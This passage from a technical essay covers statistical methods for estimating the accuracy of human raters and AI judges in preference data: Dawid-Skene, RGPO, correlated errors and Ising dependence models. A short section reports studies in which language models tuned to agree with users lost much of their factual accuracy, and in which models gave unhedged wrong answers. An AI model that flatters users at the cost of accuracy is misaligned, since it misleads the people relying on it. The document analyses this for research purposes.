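So far each rater has had one accuracy. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) solves a more general problem, in which a judge's accuracy may be higher when the right answer is "yes" than when it is "no". The judges in the paper are computer classifiers, but the algebra is the same for people. Three judges can vote in eight patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns sum to one, so seven of them can vary freely. There are also seven unknowns: how often "yes" is right, and two accuracies for each of the three judges. If the judges' errors are independent, only two sets of values fit the frequencies. When "yes" and "no" are right equally often and each judge is equally accurate on both, the solution reduces to the three-rater formula.

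If the errors are correlated, the equations sometimes have an impossible solution, such as a complex number or an accuracy above 1, and Corrada-Emmanuel rejects trios of judges when this happens. Scoring each judge against the majority vote can't reveal correlated errors this way, because the result is always between 0 and 1. Corrada-Emmanuel also rejects some solutions because they are irrational numbers, since the true accuracies on a finite test are ratios of whole numbers. That criterion is too strict for human votes, because even raters who err independently will have slightly correlated errors in a finite sample by chance.

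A plausible solution does not prove independence either. Suppose Ben and Carla start to share some errors, so their agreement rises from 43% to 61%, and nothing else changes. The three-rater formula now gives Ben an accuracy of 89%, and Ana and Carla 67% each. These figures all look plausible, but the formula has ranked Ana, the most accurate of the three, joint last.

A fourth judge makes such problems easier to spot. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) repeats the calculation for each of the four trios that four judges can form. Each judge belongs to three trios, so if errors are independent, the three estimates of that judge's accuracy should differ only by sampling error. But every judge has to label every item, which Corrada-Emmanuel concedes would be too expensive for crowdsourced work.

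### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the Dawid-Skene model and several variants. The model can use votes from raters who each judged a different subset of the items. It gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table with one row for each possible right answer and one column for each possible vote. The entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that rater j votes for k when t is right, so the diagonal holds the probabilities of correct votes. The model also includes π_t, the share of items for which t is right.

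If the matrices were known, Bayes' theorem would give the probability of each right answer from the votes:

P(t is right) is proportional to π_t × C_1(t, y_1) × C_2(t, y_2) × …,

where y_j is the vote of rater j and the product covers everyone who voted on the item. If the right answers were known, the matrices would be simple to calculate by counting. Since neither is known, the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between them:

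1. Make a first guess at the right answers, usually from the votes. If two of three raters chose B, then B might start with a probability of 2/3.
2. Recalculate each confusion matrix, counting every vote in proportion to these probabilities. C_j(t, k) is the total probability of t over the items on which rater j voted for k, divided by the total probability of t over all items on which j voted. Set π_t to the average probability of t.
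3. Use the new matrices to recalculate the probability of each right answer.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the algorithm has reached accuracies of 85%, 70% and 55% for Ana, Ben and Carla, with errors spread evenly over the wrong candidates. On one comparison Ana picks A, while Ben and Carla pick B. The relative weights are

- A: 0.85 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.01275
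- B: 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.01925
- C and D: 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.00075 each.

B therefore has a probability of 57% and A has 38%. When the algorithm next updates the accuracies, Ana gets credit for 0.38 of a correct vote on this comparison, and Ben and Carla each get credit for 0.57. If Carla had agreed with Ana, A would have had a probability of 87%.

The likelihood of the recorded votes never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a local optimum, a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. The usual precaution is to run it from several starting points and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

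A different problem, label switching, arises because the model doesn't determine which of its labels stands for which right answer. If the labels are swapped and the rows of every rater's matrix are reordered to match, the model fits the votes equally well. With four possible answers, every solution has 24 such versions. Starting the fit from the majority vote usually leads to the version in which raters do better than chance. For two answers, Han and colleagues instead add a constraint that rules out raters who do worse than chance. They warn against using this constraint when some raters are adversarial.

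Pullin and colleagues point out that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. A zero in a confusion matrix means that one vote can rule out an answer, however many other raters chose it. Their software prevents these zeros with a prior, which works roughly like adding a few imaginary votes to every row of the matrix.

### What a confusion matrix means for preference data

In medical data, the categories of a confusion matrix can be diseases, so the matrix can show that a doctor recognizes one disease well and another badly. In preference data, the categories are usually positions on the screen, such as "first response" and "second response". If the order is random, the responses in the two positions don't differ systematically, so the matrix cannot show that a rater is fooled by length or is bad at judging code. It can show position bias and, if there is a "tie" category, how readily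 a rater declines to choose.

Position bias can distort the accuracy estimate, depending on how the responses were shuffled. Suppose each rater reads carefully 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first of two responses, which makes the rater right 80% of the time. If the order is drawn separately for each rater, their errors are independent. Two such raters agree 68% of the time, and the basic formula correctly gives 80%. If both see the same order, they pick the same wrong response more often, so they agree 76% of the time and the formula gives 86%. A confusion matrix over positions could correct this if the dataset records the order each rater saw.

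When there are no ties and no shared position bias, there is little reason to fit the whole matrix. With four candidates, it has 12 free entries per rater, and many raters cast too few votes to estimate them. A model with one accuracy per rater often suits the data better, and its update is simply to set a rater's accuracy to the average probability that the candidates they picked were right. Han and colleagues similarly recommend using the same error rate for two options without a natural order, such as two consumer brands.

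### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) uses the full Dawid-Skene model to train language models on preference data. Its method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), has three labels: response A is better, response B is better, or the two are tied. Each rater has a three-by-three confusion matrix. After running EM, the method drops every comparison whose most probable label is a tie and trains on the inferred winners of the rest.

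Each rater also gets a reliability score, the average of the three diagonal entries of the matrix. These scores determine how much each comparison counts in training. The method ignores tie votes at this stage and calculates the share of reliability behind each response. If P_A and P_B are these shares, then

s = 1 + P_A log₂ P_A + P_B log₂ P_B

is 1 when the raters are unanimous and 0 when they are evenly split. The training weight is ½(tanh(s) + 1) at the default setting.

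With four equally reliable raters, this formula gives a 2-2 split a weight of 0.50, a 3-1 split 0.59 and a unanimous vote 0.88. A unanimous comparison therefore counts less than twice as much as an evenly split one, although Huang and colleagues write that contentious comparisons get a minimal weight.

They tested the method on 10,461 comparisons from MultiPref, with votes from 227 raters, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 has no rater identities, so they treated each position in the list of annotations as one rater. The "six annotators" are therefore six positions, each of which may contain scores from many people.

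The baselines were DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, and two variants, SimPO and IPO. All three used the same votes but gave all raters equal weight. Huang and colleagues trained two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and measured how often their answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks. The table shows win rates on one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. Before this training, the rates were 30.28% for Llama and 49.12% for Qwen.

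| Dataset | Method | Llama, baseline | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, baseline | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.55 | 38.30 | 50.82 | 51.95 |
| MultiPref | SimPO | 60.45 | 63.29 | 73.09 | 80.05 |
| MultiPref | IPO | 42.04 | 42.94 | 54.56 | 55.82 |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.78 | 31.82 | 44.34 | 46.42 |
| HelpSteer2 | SimPO | 28.62 | 40.32 | 31.01 | 38.46 |
| HelpSteer2 | IPO | 38.72 | 38.78 | 47.56 | 48.19 |

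The paper reports 36 such comparisons, including win rates without the length correction and results on a harder benchmark, Arena-Hard. RGPO did better in 32 of them, 15 by a statistically significant margin. The largest gains were with SimPO, which had performed very poorly on HelpSteer2. Llama's Arena-Hard win rate fell from 36.9% before training to 6.1% with plain SimPO, and with RGPO it still fell to 26.1%. With DPO and IPO, the median gain was 1.2 points, and only five of the 24 differences were significant.

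It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from knowing who the raters are. On MultiPref with DPO and Llama, the training weights alone did not help: without the reliability-based labels, the Arena-Hard win rate was 42.5%, compared with 43.7% for plain DPO and 46.6% for the full method. The labels clearly matter more, but they also change how many comparisons remain. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties and dropped them, compared with 12% for the baseline. (This probably also explains why training took 19% less time per epoch, which Huang and colleagues credit to cleaner data. RGPO trained on 19% fewer comparisons.)

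Huang and colleagues tested a simpler filter based on raters' stated confidence. Training on the filtered votes gave a score of 45.2% on Arena-Hard, about halfway between plain DPO and RGPO, although the filter removed only 4% of the votes. A better test of whether rater identities help would drop as many comparisons as RGPO does but choose them by vote split alone.

The reliability scores average 0.646 on MultiPref and 0.617 on HelpSteer2, but these are not accuracies in the sense used here. A rater who never calls a tie scores zero on the "tie" row, so even if they pick the right winner 85% of the time when there is one, their score would be only 0.57.

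In the MultiPref labels, response A won 59.5% of comparisons with equal weights, and response B won 28.2%. Random order should make these shares about equal, so perhaps the stored order was not random, or the raters had a strong position bias. If response A came more often from a stronger model, the confusion matrices would partly describe how raters judged particular models.

### Do the scores allow for difficulty?

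Huang and colleagues' model has no term for difficulty. They write that their scores account for it, so that a rater who judged many ambiguous comparisons "will not be unfairly penalized", but a simple example shows that this claim is wrong.

Suppose Dana and Eli are equally skilled. Both are right on 95% of easy comparisons and 55% of hard ones, but Dana's comparisons are 80% easy and Eli's are 20% easy. Even if the algorithm found every right answer, the update would set each rater's estimated accuracy to the share of their votes that were right, which is 87% for Dana and 63% for Eli.

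The tie label can make this worse. If an ambiguous comparison splits 2-2 and the algorithm labels it a tie, all four raters count as wrong because they picked a winner. The scores are fair only if raters get a similar mix of comparisons, which random assignment would ensure. In HelpSteer2 the mix may differ between slots, for example if later slots were filled only when the first raters disagreed. A low score for such a slot would then reflect harder comparisons instead of worse raters.

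The Bayesian models of Han and colleagues do have a difficulty term. In one of the simpler versions, rater j is right on item i with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(α_j − β_i))),

where α_j is the rater's ability and β_i is the item's difficulty. Dana and Eli would have the same ability, with a gap α − β of 2.9 on easy comparisons and 0.2 on hard ones. The fuller versions add a term for how sharply an item separates good raters from bad ones, and another for the chance of guessing it correctly.

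A comparison's difficulty is hard to estimate from four or five votes, so these models rely on a prior distribution that keeps most difficulties close to average. Separating ability from difficulty also requires overlap between groups of raters. If Dana's group judged only easy comparisons and Eli's only hard ones, with nobody in both groups, we could not tell from the votes whether Eli's group was less able or had the harder work.

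Other models describe how raters use a scale. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) analyzed the seven-point scores that 15 raters gave to summaries of news articles. They used a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how harsh each rater is and how much each one keeps to the middle of the scale. T5 ranked first among the summarization models on the raw scores. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. However, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted each summarization model's scores separately, so the new ranking depends on the separate scales being comparable.

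Harshness matters much less when raters choose between responses, because a rater who takes one point off everything still picks the same winner. Correcting for harshness is useful for average scores but not for best-of-K votes. Keeping to the middle of the scale can still matter when a dataset derives preferences from scores, as RGPO does with HelpSteer2, because close scores produce more ties.

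### Averaging individual accuracies

The raters' accuracies can be averaged by rater or by vote. Suppose Ana and Ben cast 100 votes each and Carla casts 800. Counting each rater once gives (85% + 70% + 55%)/3 = 70%, while counting each vote once gives 59.5%. The average by vote describes the labels in the dataset, so it is the right one for training a reward model on them. The average by rater better predicts the accuracy of new raters hired from the same pool.

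Accuracy estimates for raters with few votes are mostly noise. If a rater with a true accuracy of 70% votes on 20 comparisons, their observed accuracy has a standard error of about 10 points, even if the right answers are known. Only comparisons that other raters also voted on help, so a rater with 200 votes but just ten shared comparisons provides little information. Huang and colleagues found several raters with scores below 0.4 and traced most of these scores to very small numbers of votes.

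The remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward the pool's average by an amount that depends on how little data the rater has. A simple version adds N imaginary votes at the average accuracy p₀:

shrunken accuracy = (correct votes + N × p₀)/(votes + N).

Pullin and colleagues use N = 8 and p₀ = 0.6 by default. With enough raters, a developer can choose both values from the data. Suppose that observed accuracies average 70% and have a standard deviation of 14 points, of which chance alone would produce 10. The true accuracies then have a standard deviation of about √(14² − 10²) ≈ 10 points. The matching number of imaginary votes is

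N = p₀(1 − p₀)/(true variance) − 1 = 0.21/0.01 − 1 = 20.

A rater who was right on all five comparisons would then have an estimated accuracy of 76% instead of 100%. For a rater who was right on 450 of 500, the estimate would drop only from 90% to 89%. When the right answers are estimated from the votes, each vote carries less information than this formula assumes, so the estimates should shrink further toward the pool's average. The hierarchical version of the Dawid-Skene model, which Pullin and colleagues also describe, estimates the pool's average and spread together with each rater's matrix.

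## What happens when raters make the same mistakes

If all raters favor long answers, they will all tend to err when the better answer is short. They then agree more often than independent raters of the same accuracy would, so the basic formula overestimates their accuracy.

### Agreement with correlated errors

For two candidates, a single number describes the problem. Score each vote 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r be the correlation between two raters' scores on the same comparison. At r = 0 they are uncorrelated, as independent errors would make them, and at r = 1 the two raters are always right or wrong together. A score has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so by the definition of correlation

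P(both right) = p² + rp(1 − p)

P(both wrong) = (1 − p)² + rp(1 − p).

Two raters agree in either case, and adding the probabilities gives

a = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − r).

Suppose that raters are right with probability 0.7 and that r is 0.3. They agree with probability 1 − 2 × 0.21 × 0.7 = 0.706, compared with 0.58 if their errors were independent. The basic formula gives an accuracy estimate of 0.82 for an agreement rate of 0.706.

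After rescaling, the equation becomes S = q² + r(1 − q²). Anyone who knew r could therefore correct the estimate:

p = ½ + ½√((S − r)/(1 − r)).

In the example, S is 0.412, the fraction under the root is 0.16, and p is 0.70 again.

With more candidates, r is not enough, because two raters who are both wrong may or may not have picked the same wrong candidate. If they match with probability θ, then

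a = p² + rp(1 − p) + θ[(1 − p)² + rp(1 − p)].

For example, raters choosing among four candidates with p = 0.5, r = 0.3 and θ = 0.6 agree 52% of the time. Independent raters with uniform errors would have to be 70% accurate to agree that often.

### Why the splits cannot reveal r

It would be convenient to estimate r from the votes, but a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti rules this out for interchangeable raters. Raters are interchangeable if the probability of a pattern of votes does not depend on who cast which vote, as when a developer draws anonymous raters at random from a very large pool. De Finetti proved that such votes behave exactly as if each comparison had its own probability t of a right vote, and the raters then voted independently with that probability. The correlation is the variance of t, rescaled:

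r = (variance of t) / (p(1 − p)).

"Raters share mistakes" and "comparisons differ in difficulty" are therefore two descriptions of the same probabilities. The vote splits do not show the important difference, which is whether t ever falls below one half.

Suppose that in 30% of comparisons one response has a feature that decides every rater's vote, such as a neat table, and that the better response has it in 70% of those cases. In the remaining comparisons, raters vote independently and are each right 70% of the time. Then t is 1 on 21% of comparisons, 0 on 9% and 0.7 on the other 70%, which gives p = 0.70 and r = 0.3, as before.

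If the 9% of comparisons on which everyone is wrong were instead so easy that everyone was right, every split would be as common as before, but accuracy would be 79% instead of 70%. The range from pairs, which runs from the agreement rate of 70.6% to the basic formula's 82%, contains the 79% but not the 70%. Its lower end depends on the best candidate always being the most common choice, which is not true in the neat tables.

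### When the favorite is the wrong answer

The damage can be worse, because a dataset with many wrong modal choices can fit the basic model perfectly. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on 85% of comparisons. On the other 15%, some feature of the worse response misleads most of them, and they are right 20% of the time. Their average accuracy is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 71%.

On both kinds of comparison, four raters in five favor the same response, so five votes split 5-0 in 32.8% of cases, 4-1 in 41.6% and 3-2 in 25.6%. Raters who are right 80% of the time on every comparison would produce the same frequencies. The test of fit will therefore not detect a problem, and the bounds from the fourth vote will converge on 80%.

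Extra votes make this worse in one respect, because they make a developer more confident in the wrong answer on 15% of comparisons. If accuracy were 80% on every comparison, the majority of five raters would be right 94% of the time and the majority of a hundred almost always. In this dataset, the majority of five is right 81% of the time, and no number of votes raises that above 85%.

If the most common choice is wrong on a fraction w of comparisons, and those comparisons otherwise resemble the rest, true competence is the apparent competence multiplied by 1 − 2w. Here the apparent competence is 0.6 and w is 0.15, so true competence is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which corresponds to an accuracy of 71%.

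Knowing who cast each vote does not solve the problem either, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, proved for biases toward a visible attribute such as length. In their model, rater k prefers response A to response B with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)))),

where r_A and r_B are the two rewards, δ is 1 for a response that has the attribute and 0 otherwise, and θ_k is the rater's bias toward it (not the matching probability θ above). Add 1 to the reward of every long response and subtract 1 from every rater's bias, and no probability changes. The votes do fix the difference between any two raters' biases, provided that shared comparisons link the raters to each other. They leave the average bias completely open. Long answers may be better, or all the raters may overrate them, and both accounts predict the same votes.

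### Testing the 2019 votes for shared mistakes

Shared mistakes become visible when two groups of raters have different habits. If the groups agree on which candidate is best and their errors are independent, S within each group is the square of that group's competence, and S between the groups is the product of the two competences. The agreement rate between groups then follows from the rates within them:

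a_between = 1/K + √((a₁ − 1/K)(a₂ − 1/K)).

The data from Ziegler and colleagues allow this test because raters and authors voted on the same best-of-four queries. The paper's main text and appendix differ on which agreement rate belongs to which kind of pair, so the table below gives new calculations for both versions.

| Figures used | Task | Two raters | Two authors | Author and rater, predicted | Author and rater, reported |
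|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendix | Sentiment | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Appendix | TL;DR | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Main text (rows swapped) | Sentiment | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Main text (rows swapped) | TL;DR | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Sentiment fits and TL;DR does not, according to the appendix, which is probably more reliable than the main text. The main text reverses the two results, so one of the tasks fails in either case.

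In the appendix figures, an author and a rater agreed about TL;DR summaries less often than two raters did, and much less often than two authors did. This suggests that raters and authors tended to favor different summaries. Hard queries don't naturally explain the low agreement, because the prediction still holds when a query lowers both groups' competence in the same proportion. A wrong summary that appeals to both groups would raise agreement between them.

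The basic formula put the raters' accuracy on TL;DR at 65%. S between the two groups is 0.17. If the authors' 77% is right and the groups share no mistakes, dividing S by the authors' competence of 0.69 gives the raters a competence of 0.25 and an accuracy of only 44%. If the raters' 65% is right instead, the same calculation implies that the authors were right only half the time. On sentiment, assuming that the authors' figure is right lowers the raters' accuracy only slightly, from 56% to 52%.

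The groups may have differed in their use of a quick check for copying, which Ziegler and colleagues suspected some raters of using. Their raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to a human-written summary 97% of the time, and the instructions penalized inaccuracy but not copying. However, the 100 queries contained only summaries from the original, untrained model, which opened by repeating the post's first three words just 1.3% of the time. The model may have copied from elsewhere in the post, and a copied summary would have stood out because only 6 of 30 of its summaries were accurate. But the explanation is weaker because raters would have had far fewer chances to use the check than they did later in training.

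Raters and authors may also have read the instructions differently. The sentiment task had only one criterion, while a good summary had to be useful, accurate and able to stand alone.

 

Quality control may have widened the gap. Scale AI dropped freelancers who did badly on queries where several trusted raters had agreed. If those trusted raters weighed the criteria differently from the authors, the filter would have selected freelancers who did the same. This would have raised agreement among raters without bringing them closer to the authors.

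The gap on TL;DR could also be due to chance. If we treat the three agreement rates as independent, the TL;DR result is about 2.6 standard errors from the prediction, and the sentiment result is about half a standard error away. Chance would produce a gap of 2.6 standard errors or more in about one test in a hundred, or in at least one of two tasks about one time in fifty. Only two authors voted on each query, so a quirk shared by a few colleagues could also have produced the gap.

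### Habits that raters share

Researchers can test whether a feature sways raters by changing that feature and keeping the rest as similar as possible. Yang and colleagues did this with length in their study of legal work. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 such comparisons. They estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Lawyers had picked the intended document 66.9% of the time, so if the estimate applies to that figure, about 6 of the 17 points above chance were not associated with length. The estimate assumes that being longer helps the better document as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues also caution that the association need not be a bias, because careful legal analysis takes space.

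Ordinary preference data show a similar pattern. In MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other response. Long responses won with log-odds of 0.99, or 73% of the time, and responses with Markdown formatting won almost exactly as often. By their theorem, we cannot tell from the votes how much of this is bias. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest length effect in its data, and length alone separated chosen from rejected responses poorly. Removing the length effect altogether can also be a mistake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two corrections for length lowered a reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

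Raters' preference for longer responses can inflate the accuracy estimate. As an invented example, suppose the better response has a quality advantage of 1 on the log-odds scale, raters add another 1 for the longer response, and the better response is longer half the time. Raters are then right 88% of the time when the better response is longer and 50% when it is shorter. Their average accuracy is 69% and r is 0.17, but the basic formula gives 77%. If the quality advantage is only 0.5, raters usually pick the wrong response when the better one is shorter. Average accuracy falls to 60% and r rises to 0.20, while the formula gives 74%.

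Raters may also share a bias toward answers that agree with the user. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four sets of instructions, which ranged from putting accuracy first to agreeing with the user at almost any cost. After repeated challenges to its answers, the accuracy-first version was right on 81.9% of factual questions, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most agreeable version. In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect and the most agreeable version 4.47.

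The participants rated conversations instead of choosing between candidates, and nobody measured the conversations' accuracy. The instructions changed tone along with agreement, so participants may have disliked the way the disagreement was expressed. Other experiments found a similar preference, up to a limit. Participants in both studies of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), ratings rose from critical to mildly affirming replies but fell when the flattery became heavy. Raters may share a preference for mild validation but dislike heavy flattery.

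A confident tone seems to make people check less. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one AI explanation each for a moral judgment and asked whether it contained an error. Participants reported one in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. These rates appear to include explanations without errors, because they average 46%, whereas participants caught 58% of actual errors. Tone had no clear effect on how much they agreed with the judgment or trusted the system. The kind of error mattered more than tone, as participants caught 69% of contradictions but only 39% of missing steps. An answer that leaves out something important could therefore mislead most of a panel.

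There is less evidence on persuasive wrong answers, and the closest comes from people working with an AI partner. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 59% of the partner's wrong turns. When the researchers added a hedge to exactly those turns, acceptance fell to 34%. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of language models' wrong answers, and whether an answer was hedged was a poor guide to whether it was right. Neither study tested whether raters accept unhedged wrong answers as readily in preference work. If they do, the modal choice will sometimes be wrong for that reason alone.

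### Dependence models for panels of AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and several judges built by one company may err together. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, replaced the independence assumption with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets. Each judge j casts a vote J_j of 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Given the right answer, the probability of a whole pattern of votes is proportional to

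exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number h_j describes how inclined judge j is to vote yes. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to say yes together and negative if they tend not to. With every coupling at zero, the judges are independent and the model reduces to a form of Dawid-Skene.

Ignoring the couplings can reverse the conclusion. In one of the paper's examples, the first and third of three judges usually vote alike, and the second usually differs from them. Suppose the first votes no and the other two vote yes. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a calculation that assumes independence gives yes a probability of 97%. The full model gives it 4%, because this pattern of votes, though rare whichever answer is correct, is about 25 times rarer when the answer is yes than when it is no.

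The paper also proves that adding judges may not help, even if each one beats chance. In an illustration that meets the theorem's conditions, 30% of a very large panel vote yes when the right answer is no. When the right answer is yes, the judges' votes are correlated, with 93% voting yes on four items in five and only 7% voting yes on the rest. Each judge is right 70% of the time when the answer is no and 76% of the time when it is yes.

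A method that assumes independence treats a 7% yes vote as overwhelming evidence for no. It therefore gets a fifth of the yes items wrong, or 10% of all items if the answers are equally common, however many judges vote. On a true no item, about 30% of the panel would vote yes, so an almost unanimous no vote must come from a yes item. A method that accounts for the couplings can use this fact, and its error rate shrinks to zero as the panel grows.

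Balasubramanian and colleagues tested their models with ten AI judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is correct. They fitted every model except the simple majority vote without using the answer key, then measured accuracy against it.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 0.804 | 0.695 | 0.561 |
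| Weighted vote, independence assumed | 0.820 | 0.694 | 0.737 |
| Ising, same couplings for both answers | 0.899 | 0.780 | 0.806 |
| Ising, different couplings for each answer | 0.912 | 0.792 | 0.801 |

The answer key for the toxicity task is a human majority vote, so measured accuracy on that task counts any mistakes that most people share as correct. On every task, the strongest coupling was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Couplings between models from the same company were on average 1.3 to 2.1 times as strong as those between models from different companies.

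The warning about shared mistakes applies to human raters better than the theorem's method does. A vendor's training sessions or a shared set of instructions could correlate raters' errors, much as shared training data correlates models' errors. But the method avoids error only because the panel behaves differently on yes and no items. In a preference comparison with the two responses in random order, "the first is better" and "the second is better" are symmetric, so couplings cannot distinguish a panel that is 93% in favor of the wrong response from one that is 93% in favor of the right one.

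Sparse data are another obstacle. Ten AI judges form only 45 pairs, and every judge can vote on every item. MultiPref's 227 raters form 25,651 pairs, and with four votes on each of 10,461 comparisons, an average pair shares about 2.4 comparisons. That is far too few to estimate a coupling for each pair, but estimating one for each pair of groups, such as experts and crowdworkers, might be feasible.

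Another approach gives each comparison a hidden factor that sways all the judges to some degree. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that when the factor's influence is weak, this is nearly the same as an Ising model in which each coupling is the product of two judges' sensitivities to the factor. It needs far fewer parameters, but for interchangeable raters it again gives de Finetti's varying t. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead uses outside information by modeling what raters know and how closely their choices are likely to match their real preferences, which can help if the model of their knowledge is right.

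### Reducing and measuring the damage

Paying raters for better performance may do little to improve it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference to how well people checked an AI's suggestions. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), which collects votes on pairs of chatbot answers, describes many of these biases as tendencies of human judgment that are hard to remove while collecting data.

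A mixed pool of raters is more promising, because groups with different habits make different mistakes. With three groups, a developer can apply the three-rater formula to groups instead of individuals, using only the agreement between groups. In an invented two-candidate example, crowdworkers and experts agree 62% of the time, crowdworkers and the developer's own staff 60%, and experts and staff 65%. These rates give S values of 0.24, 0.20 and 0.30. The crowdworkers' squared competence is 0.24 × 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.16, so their accuracy is 70%.

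If two crowdworkers agree 70.6% of the time, the basic formula would give them an accuracy of 82%. Within the group, S is 0.412, and solving 0.412 = 0.16 + 0.84r gives r = 0.3. This estimate includes only the mistakes that crowdworkers share with each other but not with the other groups. If everyone overrates long answers, agreement between groups is inflated too, and the true r is higher than 0.3.

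A developer can test whether instructions contribute to shared mistakes by varying them. Half of the raters could choose as usual while the other half first list the factual errors in each response. If agreement between the halves is much lower than agreement within them predicts, the instructions are affecting the votes. For ambiguous tasks, Ziegler and colleagues similarly suggested having raters describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, since two people who disagree about the worst flaw may still accept that both flaws are real. For a suspected cue such as length, the reversal that Yang and colleagues used is a more direct test. Ferrara and colleagues propose estimating the shared level of bias from a small set of judgments by raters known to be unbiased, although such raters are hard to find.

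When none of this is possible, a developer can at least show how the accuracy estimate depends on r. The table applies the corrected formula for two candidates to three agreement rates. The middle rate, 72.6%, is from the InstructGPT raters.

| r | a = 0.65 | a = 0.726 | a = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
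| 0.4 | impossible | 0.65 | 0.79 |

Shared mistakes change the estimate less when agreement is high. Raising r from 0 to 0.2 lowers estimated accuracy by four points in the right-hand column and nearly ten in the left. If raters do no worse than chance, r cannot exceed S, so one cell is impossible.

If accuracy is below the agreement rate, as with 0.65 in the middle column, the raters' favorite must be the wrong response in some comparisons. Accuracy falls below the agreement rate once the correlation r passes 1 − 1/(2a), which is 0.31 for the InstructGPT raters. Differences in difficulty alone could explain a correlation below that value, but not one above it. A developer who thinks a higher correlation is plausible should expect the raters' favorite to be wrong in some of the dataset's comparisons.

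## Checking the estimate with repeated questions and reference labels

When raters disagree, the votes don't show whether some were careless or whether they wanted different things. A developer can find out by asking the same rater the same question again. Raters may also agree and still be wrong. Checking for this requires reference labels, which are answers from a more trusted source, such as an expert panel or a checkable fact.

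### Asking the same rater twice

In a hypothetical dataset, every comparison pairs a long answer with a short one. Half of a large pool of raters always prefer the long answer, and the other half always prefer the short one. The votes split about 50-50 and two randomly chosen raters agree about half the time, so S is 0 and the basic formula gives an accuracy of 50%. Raters who voted by coin toss would get the same figure. But if everyone votes on the same comparisons again a week later, the raters with fixed preferences repeat every choice, while the coin-tossers repeat about half of theirs.

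The formula's estimate of 50% average accuracy for the raters with firm tastes is correct if the instructions ask for short answers. If the standard is instead each rater's considered preference, everyone is right and the estimate is 50 points too low.

Most pools are probably somewhere in between, and we can tell where from how often raters repeat their own choices (their self-consistency). The InstructGPT raters disagreed with each other about 27% of the time. If each of them would reverse 10% of their own choices on a second viewing (an invented figure), reversals would explain 10 of the 27 points. The other 17 would come from lasting differences between people, which could be in taste, skill or how they read the instructions.

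The earlier bounds also apply to two votes from the same rater on the same question, if "right" means the choice that rater would make most often. If there are two candidates and the rater's two votes agree 90% of the time, the rater's accuracy by that standard is between 90% and 95%.

A repeated question should come late enough for the rater to have forgotten their first vote. It should also show the responses in reverse order, so that a rater who always clicks on the first response will contradict their earlier choice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to catch raters who vote at random, since they have a 0.6% chance of repeating 16 or more choices out of 20. A rater with a true self-consistency of 90% would fall short of 16 only 4% of the time. But 20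 repeats are too few to rank ordinary raters, because a self-consistency rate of 80% has a standard error of 9 percentage points.

### How many repeats or expert checks it takes

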